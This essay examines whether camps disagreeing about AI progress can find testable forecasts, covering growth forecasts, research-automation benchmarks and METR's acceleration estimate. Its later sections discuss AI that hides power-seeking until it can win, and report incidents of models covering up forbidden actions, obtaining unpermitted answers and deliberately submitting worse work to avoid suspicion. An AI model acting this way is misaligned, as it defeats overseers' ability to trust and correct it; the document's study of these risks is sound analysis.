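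The forecasts of economists and AI experts are also too close together to test soon. Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports that, in the rapid scenario, the median forecast for GDP growth in 2030 is 3.7% among AI experts and 3.3% among economists. If ordinary booms and recessions move growth by about 1.5 points in either direction, even 5% growth would be only about 1.3 times as likely under the AI experts' forecast as under the economists'. The gap is wider for 2050, when the AI experts expect 5.3% and the economists 3.5%.

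Other economists have forecast how much growth AI will add. Karger and colleagues cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate of about 0.07 percentage points a year and a range of 0.4 to 1.3 points from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The two use different measures of productivity, but the disagreement is real, since over ten years they come to roughly 0.7% and between 4% and 14%. Nobody will be able to observe how fast the economy would have grown without AI, so a forecast of total growth can serve as a resolution criterion but neither of these estimates can.

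### Observations that would separate the camps

The two sides could start with software, where supporters of rapid change will find it hardest to say that AI isn't good enough yet. For the whole economy, they would first have to agree on a threshold. They could use the point in the rapid scenario at which AI surpasses all freelance programmers, customer service agents, paralegals and clerical workers and costs no more than they do. A panel that both sides trust would announce when AI had reached that point, and a three-year period would then begin.

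Neither camp has signed the following terms, but they follow fairly naturally from what each side says:

| Observation | Counts against slow diffusion | Counts against rapid change |
|---|---|---|
| Extra pull requests from adopting AI in code projects begun before 2022, at ten companies, by the end of 2027 | At least 40% | Under 15% |
| Extra releases by developers who adopt the newest agents, by the end of 2028 | At least 100% | Under 50% |
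| Total use of new apps in their first three months, 2028 compared with 2025 | Up by at least half | No increase |
| Average annual GDP growth in the three years after AI meets the threshold | At least 5% | Under 3% |

The first two rows could repeat the methods of He and colleagues and of Demirer and colleagues. The last row uses GDP rather than output per hour because output per hour can also rise when firms lay off their least productive workers. It excludes employment because Narayanan and Kapoor say their expectations about AI's effect on labour are already at the more aggressive end among economists, so heavy job losses might not surprise them much.

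The early rows are quick to check but matter least to the larger dispute. A supporter of slow diffusion could be wrong on all three software rows and reply that programming is unusual, because a program can be tested in seconds and a drug can't. That would be fair, but the supporter would have to give up the claim that the slow human steps in software will stay slow. Growth after the threshold matters to both sides. But the economists' and AI experts' forecasts for 2030 both fall between 3% and 5%, a range in which neither camp would have to concede. And if AI never meets the threshold, the period for measuring growth won't begin.

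## Why did two rival camps find so few near-term disagreements?

Nobody has agreed to the terms in that table, but members of the two camps have looked for terms of their own. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research during 2027 and soon far surpasses people. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* came out the same month. That July the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, held a workshop on automating AI research. Kapoor, Larsen and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini spent two days there looking for near-term questions on which the camps strongly disagreed, and were surprised that they couldn't find any.

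Carlini then drafted a list of what the camps agreed on, and both sides revised it until it represented their views. They published it that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025).

### The shared forecasts

Much of the joint essay depends on the term "strong AGI", which the group uses for AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything people do, only faster and cheaper. Both camps expect AI to behave like a normal technology until then. They also agree that if strong AGI arrived and came into use within ten years, the world would not be normal at all. For the next few years they forecast that:

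- by 2027 or 2028, AI could possibly match or beat experts on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and perhaps on all three versions of ARC-AGI
- at the end of 2029, it would be no great surprise if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website
- strong AGI probably won't arrive before 2029
- in early 2029, people will still do most jobs, and AI won't be able to discover new science independently

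The group also recorded its differences. Narayanan and Kapoor think the benchmarks have poor construct validity, meaning they don't measure what people take them to measure. A model could fix programming problems better than any human and still be unable to replace a software engineer. The *AI 2027* team accepts that scores and usefulness differ, but thinks the gap is smaller. The team treats some benchmarks as important evidence of how close automated research is, including RE-Bench, a set of day-long AI research tasks. It expects the flaws in everyday agents to disappear within ten years, and plausibly within five. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that to take much longer, and think people will outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

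### Agreement up to a threshold

The two camps disagree about what happens once AI automates AI research, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect other bottlenecks, such as a lack of real-world data, to hold progress back. Until then, both camps predict better models and gradual adoption, so observing these gives almost no evidence about which camp is right (the likelihood ratio is close to 1).

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, calls its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor "paradigmatic". It expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, and to become capable enough to make Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments about what AI can't do irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the core of their thesis is a causal account of how technology affects society,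 not any specific impact. People who disagree about a causal account may not disagree about any particular event in the next two years.

The two camps could also agree on the word "probably" while holding different forecasts. When the essay came out, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035, compared with 2028, 2031 and 2031 that April. Someone with a median of 2030 might give strong AGI a 35% chance of arriving before 2029, while a sceptic might give it 3%. Both would agree that it probably won't arrive by then. If it did, the result would favour the first person by a likelihood ratio of about 12, but if it didn't, the result would favour the sceptic by only about 1.5 (0.97 / 0.65). The two camps therefore had a disagreement they could test by a set date, but the likelier outcome would be only weak evidence for either side.

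*AI 2027* also described faster progress than its own writers thought most likely. When a sceptic posted *My AI predictions for 2027*, Lifland replied that he agreed with most of them in the median case, and that the scenario was at roughly his 80th percentile for speed. He disputed the claim that AI still couldn't tell a novel, funny joke, but the two sides would learn little about superintelligence from a joint test of that.

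### How *AI 2027* graded itself

Unlike the joint essay, the AI 2027 scenario made many numerical predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared them with events and found that quantitative progress was roughly 65% of the forecast pace. By July 2026, with more data, they put it at about 75%.

The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. The overall grade depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category to keep those seven from dominating. A plain average of the 15 would have given 75% in February.

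In the scenario, the "takeoff" from automated coding to superintelligence begins about 21 months after publication and ends after about 33. Applying the grade to this timeline gives later dates. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff would begin after 32 months (late 2027) and end after 51 (mid-2029). At 75%, it would begin after 28 months (August 2027) and end after 44 (December 2028). These dates assume that the takeoff happens, which is the point in dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept a grade of 100% for 2025 and still reject all of the scenario's predictions for late 2027. They also published no comparable list of numbers, so nobody can say whether their account would have scored better.

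Some of the grades were easy to misread. The blogger at Second Thoughts took one figure to mean that uplift in AI research had reached only 17% of what the team had predicted. Kokotajlo and Lifland explained in the comments that they had mostly lowered their estimate of where uplift stood when the scenario began, and that uplift had since grown about as they expected. They pointed instead to AI companies' revenue, which had exceeded the scenario's prediction. The blogger agreed that revenue was extraordinarily high for such a young technology, but thought it was very low for systems as capable as the benchmark scores implied. The revenue figure thus supported both the claim that AI was spreading fast and the claim that something was holding it back.

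### The shared forecasts in late 2026

The benchmark forecast is doing well, even on ARC-AGI-3, the hardest case on the list. Everyday agents still make strange mistakes. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) links to reports that Claude, during tests and internal use, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide and submitted incomplete visa applications on a government website. These incidents fit the forecast about unreliable agents, but they are too few to establish a failure rate. That forecast is also hard to prove wrong, because the group said only that continued failure wouldn't surprise them much.

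Both camps' forecast that AI would still be unable to discover new science by itself may already be wrong. More than two years before the forecast's target date, AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, one of them in 88 hours. The camps never said whether mathematics counts as science or how much human help AI could receive and still be credited with making a discovery by itself. If mathematics counts and light guidance is allowed, both camps were wrong.

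A surprise shared by both camps counts against both without favouring either. Suppose each camp had given an event a 10% chance and a third party had given it 60%. If the event happened, an observer who started with equal confidence in all three should end up with 75% in the third party and 12.5% in each camp. Major AI companies were the third party here. The joint essay mentions that they said they would automate AI research and reach superintelligence by 2027 or 2028, earlier than either camp thought likely. The companies are harder to credit than the arithmetic suggests, because they seldom said what should happen before then. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* includes this complaint, along with a wish that Anthropic had made more precise forecasts for the period before powerful AI.

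The two camps reacted very differently to the year's events, and both happened to publish on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) started from a METR estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. They calculated that AI alone made progress 1.7 times as fast, a speed-up that came five months earlier than in their scenario. Less than three months before, under even their most aggressive model, the chance of such a large speed-up by November had been below 4%. They now expect an AI researcher better than any human team in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028, which is close to the joint essay's definition of strong AGI. This camp has therefore more or less withdrawn the forecast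 it signed nearly a year earlier, that strong AGI probably won't arrive before 2029.

Kapoor and colleagues announced a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, on the same day. Their view of diffusion hadn't changed, and a year of dramatic progress can do little to bring two camps together when one of them considers that progress irrelevant.

### The metrics

At the end of the joint essay, the group said it was working on metrics to help tell the two futures apart before either arrived. Each camp has meanwhile set out its own measures.

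The *AI 2027* team long relied on the time horizon, METR's measure of how long a coding task AI can complete. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because time horizons were doubling faster than the team had thought. But Kokotajlo had also lowered the time horizon he thought automated coding would require, from three years to one, because a new Claude model impressed him. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) was calling the weaknesses of forecasting from time horizons "huge", since nobody knows what time horizon would be enough, or whether any would. The team now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, with revenue as another guide. A camp that can't settle what its own measure means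 will struggle to get the other camp to accept it.

Kapoor and colleagues object that most existing measures of automated AI research use tasks where success is easy to check. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on such tasks and on open-ended ones. Their project, CRUX, gives AI agents long, messy assignments, including open-ended AI research. Expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers, and the team plans to repeat the exercise regularly with better models.

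### Changing one's mind without a test

Three days after the two camps published, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed or nearly changed sides. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

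Reports from inside AI companies influenced Patel's view, but mathematics was a major reason for it. AI has advanced fastest on well-defined problems whose answers can be checked. Patel argues that AI research consists largely of such problems, because companies care whether a new method trains better models, not whether anyone has a deep theory of why it works. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven with a million-dollar reward, without being able to do either.

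This is a reasonable argument, and Patel had some basis for it before the results came in. Two years earlier he had asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, why models that knew so much weren't connecting ideas to make new discoveries. When models began to make them, he took it seriously. But he hadn't said beforehand how far such discoveries would change his view, and no opponent had agreed that mathematics was a fair guide to AI research. Kapoor and colleagues can interpret the same theorems as progress on only one side of the chasm they describe. Whether Patel changed his view too much depends on how much of AI research is easy to check, which the theorems don't show.

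His change of mind was also narrower than it sounds. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he answers a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like what Patel describes. Patel still holds that today's models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities, and that expecting them to automate all office work is naive.

### Would a better search have found more?

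The search was limited to three people, two days and strongly held disagreements. Lifland himself objected when Second Thoughts claimed that the two views "do not diverge" before strong AGI arrives. He said plenty of earlier evidence would point one way or the other, though people would have to interpret it carefully. The blogger conceded the point and changed the wording to "do not diverge much".

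Some evidence suggests that better questions exist. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records) said they would learn little from AI beating humans on the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, since many already expected it by 2027. But if AI beat human researchers at month-long, open-ended projects, both groups would put the chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress at around 20%.

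But other searches for disagreement have also found less than expected. Patel brought Kokotajlo together with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind whose median forecast for full automation is 2040. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that they agreed on much more than he had expected. Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at more than 50% and Erdil put it at about 20%, but neither considered the difference huge.

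The searchers at CSET may have been asking the wrong question. They looked for events that the camps predicted differently, which misses events that both camps think unlikely but that would be strong evidence if they happened. Suppose the sudden speed-up at Anthropic had a 6% chance if an intelligence explosion was near and a 0.5% chance if it wasn't. Someone who was 50% confident that an explosion was near would have given the speed-up about a 3% chance, and someone who was 5% confident would have given it about 1%. Those forecasts are close, but the speed-up was 12 times as likely if an explosion was near, so when it came, the first person should have moved to 92% and the second to 39%. To find such events, the camps would have to ask each other what they would conclude if an event happened, as well as whether they expect it.

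The two camps may now have a near-term disagreement to test as well. A team that expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 should expect AI agents to write acceptable research papers by the end of that year. Kapoor and colleagues, who see the chasm growing, presumably don't. The camps could choose the CRUX reviewers together and hide from them which papers people wrote. Suppose the camps agreed that the reviewers would accept the agents' papers with probability 0.7 if fully automated AI research was near, and 0.1 if it wasn't. A rejection would then lower someone's confidence that it was near from 60% to 33%, and an acceptance would raise a sceptic's from 10% to 44%.

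Even if that test went against Narayanan and Kapoor, they could still expect AI to spread slowly through hospitals and courts. But they have written that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does start improving itself.

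## Can the automation of AI research be measured before it is complete?

AI R&D automation, the use of AI to do the research and engineering that improves AI, has already begun, so people can measure how far it has gone before it is complete. People disagree about whether progress will keep speeding up with no obvious limit, or whether the work AI can't do and a shortage of computing power for experiments will hold it back.

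Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, the report of the CSET workshop where Kapoor, Larsen and Carlini met, describe four ways it could go:

- Explosion: AI does a growing share of the research, which becomes perhaps 20% more productive at first, then 10, 100 and 1,000 times as productive. Work that was hard to automate soon stops being hard, because progress is so fast.
- Fizzle: AI's share grows in the same way, but the research doesn't improve AI enough to keep the process going, and abilities level off early.
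- Amdahl's law: people still have to do some of the work, such as devising whole research programmes, and this sets the pace.
- Expanding pie: whenever AI takes over one activity, researchers find that further progress needs something new that AI can't yet do. Progress may be very fast, but people remain central to it.

At first all four look much the same, because AI does more of the work each year and research speeds up.

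### Why new data may not settle it

Toner and colleagues found that people on each side can explain why contrary evidence is only temporary. In mid-2025, for example, the best models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could reply that the models only lacked good software for the job and would improve once they had it.

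The other example goes the opposite way. AI can do a growing share of research tasks. Someone who expects fast progress will say that automating these tasks speeds up the automation of the rest. Someone who expects slow progress can reply that these tasks are unusually easy to describe and check, so AI is only reaching the next obstacle sooner.

It is much easier to test whether AI is held back by trouble using a mouse than whether its progress will reach a limit. Developers can improve the software and see whether the trouble with the mouse goes away, but nobody can tell whether a limit exists until AI reaches it.

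The workshop's participants still wanted better indicators, meaning things people can observe now and expect to change before a later event. Some are general abilities that automated research would probably need, such as finishing tasks that take a person months, coping with messy instructions and learning new skills on the job. Others are practices inside AI companies, such as how they divide their research budgets, whom they hire, how large the tasks they give to AI are and how long they keep their best models to themselves. These company indicators reflect real work, but they tend to come late and companies often keep them secret.

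Benchmarks can give earlier warning. Toner and colleagues arrange the tasks that benchmarks might cover as a ladder, with software and hardware engineering at the bottom, followed by conducting experiments, then ideation (proposing experiments and interpreting the results), and finally strategy and leadership. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs. They warn that there may be little sign of progress on those rungs until shortly before full automation, and suggest tracking how long AI takes to climb from each rung to the next. That would help most if the rungs were about equally far apart, which people who expect progress to stall partway up would deny.

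### Two unpublished papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) reports the CRUX test in which experts rejected the agents' papers. The test used the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to a leading AI conference but not yet made public. One question was whether a language model's personality can be broken down into traits and controlled by changing the model's parameters. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data has become less accurate. An agent tried to answer each question, and researchers who had written the original papers graded the results as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. The agents couldn't look up the answers, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

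Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in model credits and additional credits for computing. The agents did nearly all the engineering unaided, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing the machines they rented. But they tested their most ambitious ideas only on small or artificial datasets and dropped those ideas within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing direction. Neither agent spent half of its $3,000. On a scale from 1 to 6, one paper scored 2 and the other scored 1.

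The study had several features of a joint test. Kirgis and colleagues asked 12 of their co-authors for predictions before the experiments began. The median respondent gave a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance, and ten of the 12 expected the agents to take shortcuts. Nine of 11 wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. Kirgis and colleagues say that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into superintelligence, and that this could have affected the study's design and interpretation. The co-authors also disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, reasoned badly or got locked into an early conclusion.

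But nobody had said what they would concede after a rejection. Two-thirds of the respondents thought the software around the model might explain a failure, so people who expected success could blame the software instead of the model. The team addressed this by repeating one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software, and that agent failed in much the same ways. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers, and a member of the core team had co-written one of the originals.

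Two rejections are only modest evidence, because most people expected them. If an enthusiast had put the chance of acceptance at 40% and a doubter at 15%, a rejection would favour the doubter by a likelihood ratio of 0.85 / 0.6, or about 1.4. An acceptance would have favoured the enthusiast by a ratio of about 2.7.

Kirgis and colleagues have invited adversarial collaborations for their next tests, which will include Opus 5 and Fable 5. They will need Anthropic's help, because it limited the public version of Fable 5 in advanced AI research. If that version failed, an enthusiast could fairly say that Anthropic's researchers have a better one.

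### Choosing the next experiment

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests one part of research, deciding what experiment to run next and what to conclude from it. A model or a human expert describes an experiment in words, and the same coding agent carries it out for everyone. Each of the eight tasks allows 40 hours on one chip, and models are compared with the best attempt by any expert who tried that task. If the best expert needs 40 hours to reach a given score and a model needs 20, the model has a multiplier of 2.

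Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with an interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and cost $282 a run, compared with about $9,100 for an expert. The best multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But when Jaffe and Sherburn measured the quality of the final result and ignored the computing it took, they found a steady doubling every 14.6 months, so the same study can be cited for or against acceleration.

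TasteVal also helps explain the CRUX result. Opus 4.8, the model whose papers the graders rejected, had a multiplier of 0.84 on TasteVal, close to the best human attempts. It did almost as well as an expert when it could see a score after each attempt, but very badly when it had to judge the quality of its own work.

Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four of the tasks. The multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Opus 4.5. With so few tasks, both drops could be due to chance. But both models lost roughly the same proportion, which is weak evidence against Kapoor's claim that the gap between checkable and open-ended tasks is growing. If it were growing, the newer model would probably have lost more.

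Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 submissions, and none of the models' submissions contained a component that was new to the research literature. None of the human experts' submissions did either, so the tasks may not require invention.

TasteVal doesn't test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer by asking models to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and another researcher would agree an estimated 77% of the time. The benchmark treats the researchers' preferences as correct, but the researchers could be wrong about which proposals would work.

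METR's time horizons mostly cover the lower levels of automation. METR paid programmers to do a set of tasks, timed them, and uses those times to measure how hard a task each model can complete. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, which takes a person about eight hours. GPT-2 could do tasks that take people two seconds, and GPT-5 could do tasks that take them around three hours. Few other measures can compare models so far apart in ability, and Toner and colleagues find the trend unusually useful for medium-term forecasts. But they think highly automated research would need AI to reliably complete tasks that take people several months. METR's tasks are also tidy. Its original tasks average about 3.7 on its own 16-point scale of messiness, while Jaffe and Sherburn rate their own tasks at 7.5.

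### Measurements inside Anthropic

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how they allocate their computing power, and how well people oversee their AI agents. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports an estimate that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

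The growth is striking, but Anthropic's own models rated who was leading, and Claude's share of the work doesn't measure how much faster the work went. Even if Claude had finished its 26% instantly, all the work together would have gone only 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. Some of that 26% may also be work that nobody would have done without AI.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tries to measure the speed of progress. METR's staff worked at the company over 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they found that Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the period before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9,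 and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

A speed-up could have causes other than AI, as the 2024 speed-up that accompanied reasoning models suggests. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. AI contributed mainly by helping researchers. Globaia's summary says that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training.

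METR's estimate is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development, but outsiders can't check much of it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers. Much of this evidence was also open to more than one interpretation, so skeptics who haven't seen it have to trust METR's judgment. The simplest remedy would be to let each camp choose one of the people who review the unredacted evidence.

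The choice of threshold matters too. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher true figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but says the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Two camps betting on whether the speed-up had reached 2 would also have struggled to settle the bet, because METR's interval extends well above and below 2.

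The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who expects rapid acceleration, wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away, with no clear bottlenecks. METR also found no obvious bottleneck for the coming year. But a doubter can still reply, as Toner and colleagues describe, that the bottlenecks exist and haven't yet begun to matter.

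### Can more thinking make up for scarce computing power?

The most likely bottleneck is computing power. AI researchers need ideas, but they also need chips to test them on, and AI could soon supply far more ideas than companies can afford to test. Economists ask how easily one can replace the other, which they measure with the elasticity of substitution. If research effort and computing power matter equally, a simple formula is

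progress = [0.5 × (research effort)^r + 0.5 × (computing power)^r]^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/elasticity

With computing power fixed at 1, the pace of progress depends heavily on the elasticity:

| Elasticity | 5 times the research effort | 40 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.95 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 8 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 13.4 | No ceiling |

Anthropic and Redwood Research already disagree about this. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it was seeing among its staff. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes that to mean researchers working about 40 times as fast, and argues that working about five times as fast would be enough. In the table, Anthropic's figure fits an elasticity of about 0.5 and Redwood's fits about 0.75. This small difference raises the ceiling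 from two to eight times the old pace.

TasteVal is relevant because a model that chooses better experiments makes more research progress with the same chips. A multiplier of 2.3 would raise the ceiling in the top row from 2 to 4.6.

Jaffe and Sherburn apply the same idea to a calculation by the economist Tom Cunningham and colleagues of when AI could keep speeding up progress by itself. By their account, this would require each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index to raise research effort by about 17%, but reported gains suggest only about 9%. Better experiments would add a second effect, because on TasteVal each extra index point makes computing power go about 16% further. With both effects, progress would sustain itself for most of the values the economists consider plausible for the benefit of better researchers.

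That result assumes that AI directs every experiment and that no research money goes to people. If a third of the spending still went to human researchers, progress would sustain itself only in the upper half of the economists' range. If experiments also took more than about 30% of spending, progress would not sustain itself at all. The calculation therefore can't persuade someone who doubts that AI will replace the last human researchers.

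### Which results should move whom?

People who expect a bottleneck could make their view testable by saying how much of the work will stay slow. Someone who thinks 30% of AI research will never go faster must also think that research overall can't exceed about 3.3 times its old pace. If METR later estimated 4 times the old pace, with errors in the same proportion as before, the interval would run from 3.2 to 5.9, which barely includes 3.3. An estimate of 5 would rule that limit out. People who expect an explosion should say how long progress could stay near twice its old pace before they would abandon their view.

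| Result | Who should change their mind | How someone could still resist |
|---|---|---|
| TasteVal's best multiplier doubles again | People who thought models had little judgment about experiments | The model can still see its score |
| Graders who don't know who wrote a paper accept several by AI agents | People who think open-ended research will stay human | Computing power may still be the limit |
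| Progress reaches five times the old pace | People who named a lower ceiling | An expanding pie allows very fast progress |
| AI leads most of the research, but progress stays near twice the old pace | People who expect an explosion | The last human tasks may be about to go |

The first result would also matter to people who already expect fast progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn put TasteVal's current trend into the AI Futures Project's model, the model's estimated chance of superintelligence before 2030 rose from 46% to 69%, though they call this a naive extrapolation.

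Ege Erdil gives an intelligence explosion before 2029 about a 20% chance, and would need a result with a likelihood ratio of 4 to reach 50%. For example, a fivefold pace by the end of 2027 might have a 40% chance if such an explosion is coming and a 10% chance if it isn't. Seeing that pace would raise Erdil's estimate to 50%, and would raise the estimate of someone who started at 50% to 80%. If it didn't happen, Erdil's estimate would fall to about 14% and the other person's to 40%.

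Evidence that AI was progressing at five times its old pace would do the most to change Erdil's mind, but it would also leave little time to act. At that pace, AI would advance as far in about ten weeks as it used to in a year.

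## Which disagreements can only be settled by dangerous systems?

If AI research reached five times its old pace, people could measure the speedup before anything went wrong. But for some of the people most worried about AI, the main question is whether an AI that could overpower humanity would try to, and they don't expect an answer in time. Optimists expect training to give such an AI roughly the goals its developers intended, which researchers call alignment, while pessimists expect it to end up with other goals, which people may not notice until it is too powerful to stop.

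### The argument that the answer comes too late

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the pessimists' case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They separate the time before any AI could defeat humanity from the time after. Their argument that tests can't settle the matter beforehand has roughly four steps:

1. The claim is about AI systems that could overpower us.
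2. Weaker systems never have that opportunity, so nobody can observe what they would do with it.
3. Both sides expect weaker systems to behave well most of the time. The optimist thinks they have good goals. The pessimist thinks they have no chance of winning yet, or haven't met the situation in which their goals lead them astray.
4. The first observation that clearly separates the two views is therefore what an AI does once it can win. If the pessimist is right, that observation is the catastrophe.

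The first step only defines the dispute. A distinction from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith helps with the second. His *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI could really get away with going rogue. Testers can stage a fake one, for instance by telling the AI that nobody is watching, but they then have to convince the AI that the situation is real.

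The third step matters most, and some people do hold both of the views it combines. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic calls most current models pretty well aligned. He would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want on full reflection over what an average human would want. But he is still very worried about future models. More good behaviour from today's models would do little to reassure him, because he already expects it.

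In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares defend the last step of the argument. They argue that an AI's mind will probably change a great deal as it becomes superintelligent, and that it may also build successors that work differently. Applying what people learn from weaker AI to the stronger kind therefore depends on an untested theory of how minds change along the way. Letting an AI reach the point where it could actually betray us would test that theory, and theories about complicated systems often fail the first time someone tries them in a new environment.

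Sceptics find this argument too convenient. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, among the critiques. The sceptics have a point, because the argument explains why evidence for the pessimist's view might be missing but doesn't supply any. But an optimist who says that superintelligent AI will be kind can't demonstrate it beforehand either. The four steps do establish that waiting for decisive evidence would be a terrible plan if the pessimist were right.

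### Would failures appear in milder forms first?

In *a non review of if anyone builds it everyone dies*, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, says he thinks people will get many attempts at making AI safe well before a mistake could end the world. To betray people successfully, an AI must want power, realise that it should wait, and hide both facts from people who are looking for them. If these traits develop gradually, some systems should want power but be bad at hiding it. Their clumsy attempts at betrayal would be a warning, and many sceptics say a convincing warning would worry them.

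Milder failures have occurred. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Anthropic documented another case in which a Claude Mythos model obtained answers it had no permission to see, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

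Barak's side can say that these incidents did little harm and gave developers something to fix. Pessimists reply that developers remove the failures they find, so the remaining ones are those they can't find. A new model might also be able to wait and hide when the previous one couldn't, as seems to happen with some abilities.

A developer could test that part of the disagreement by fixing a known failure in one model, then training the next, more capable model with the same safety methods. Both sides would first predict how often the failure will return in any form. The optimist should expect it to stay rare. If fixes held for several generations, the pessimist could still say that the last step will be different, but would have to explain why the earlier steps were not.

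A Lawfare review says the thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book depends on three questions they may be unable to settle: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman AI. The second question is mostly about what AI can do, which researchers can often measure safely.

### What an AI can do

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. The hardest network so far, Zero Energy, has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run, without human help. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that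 GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs.

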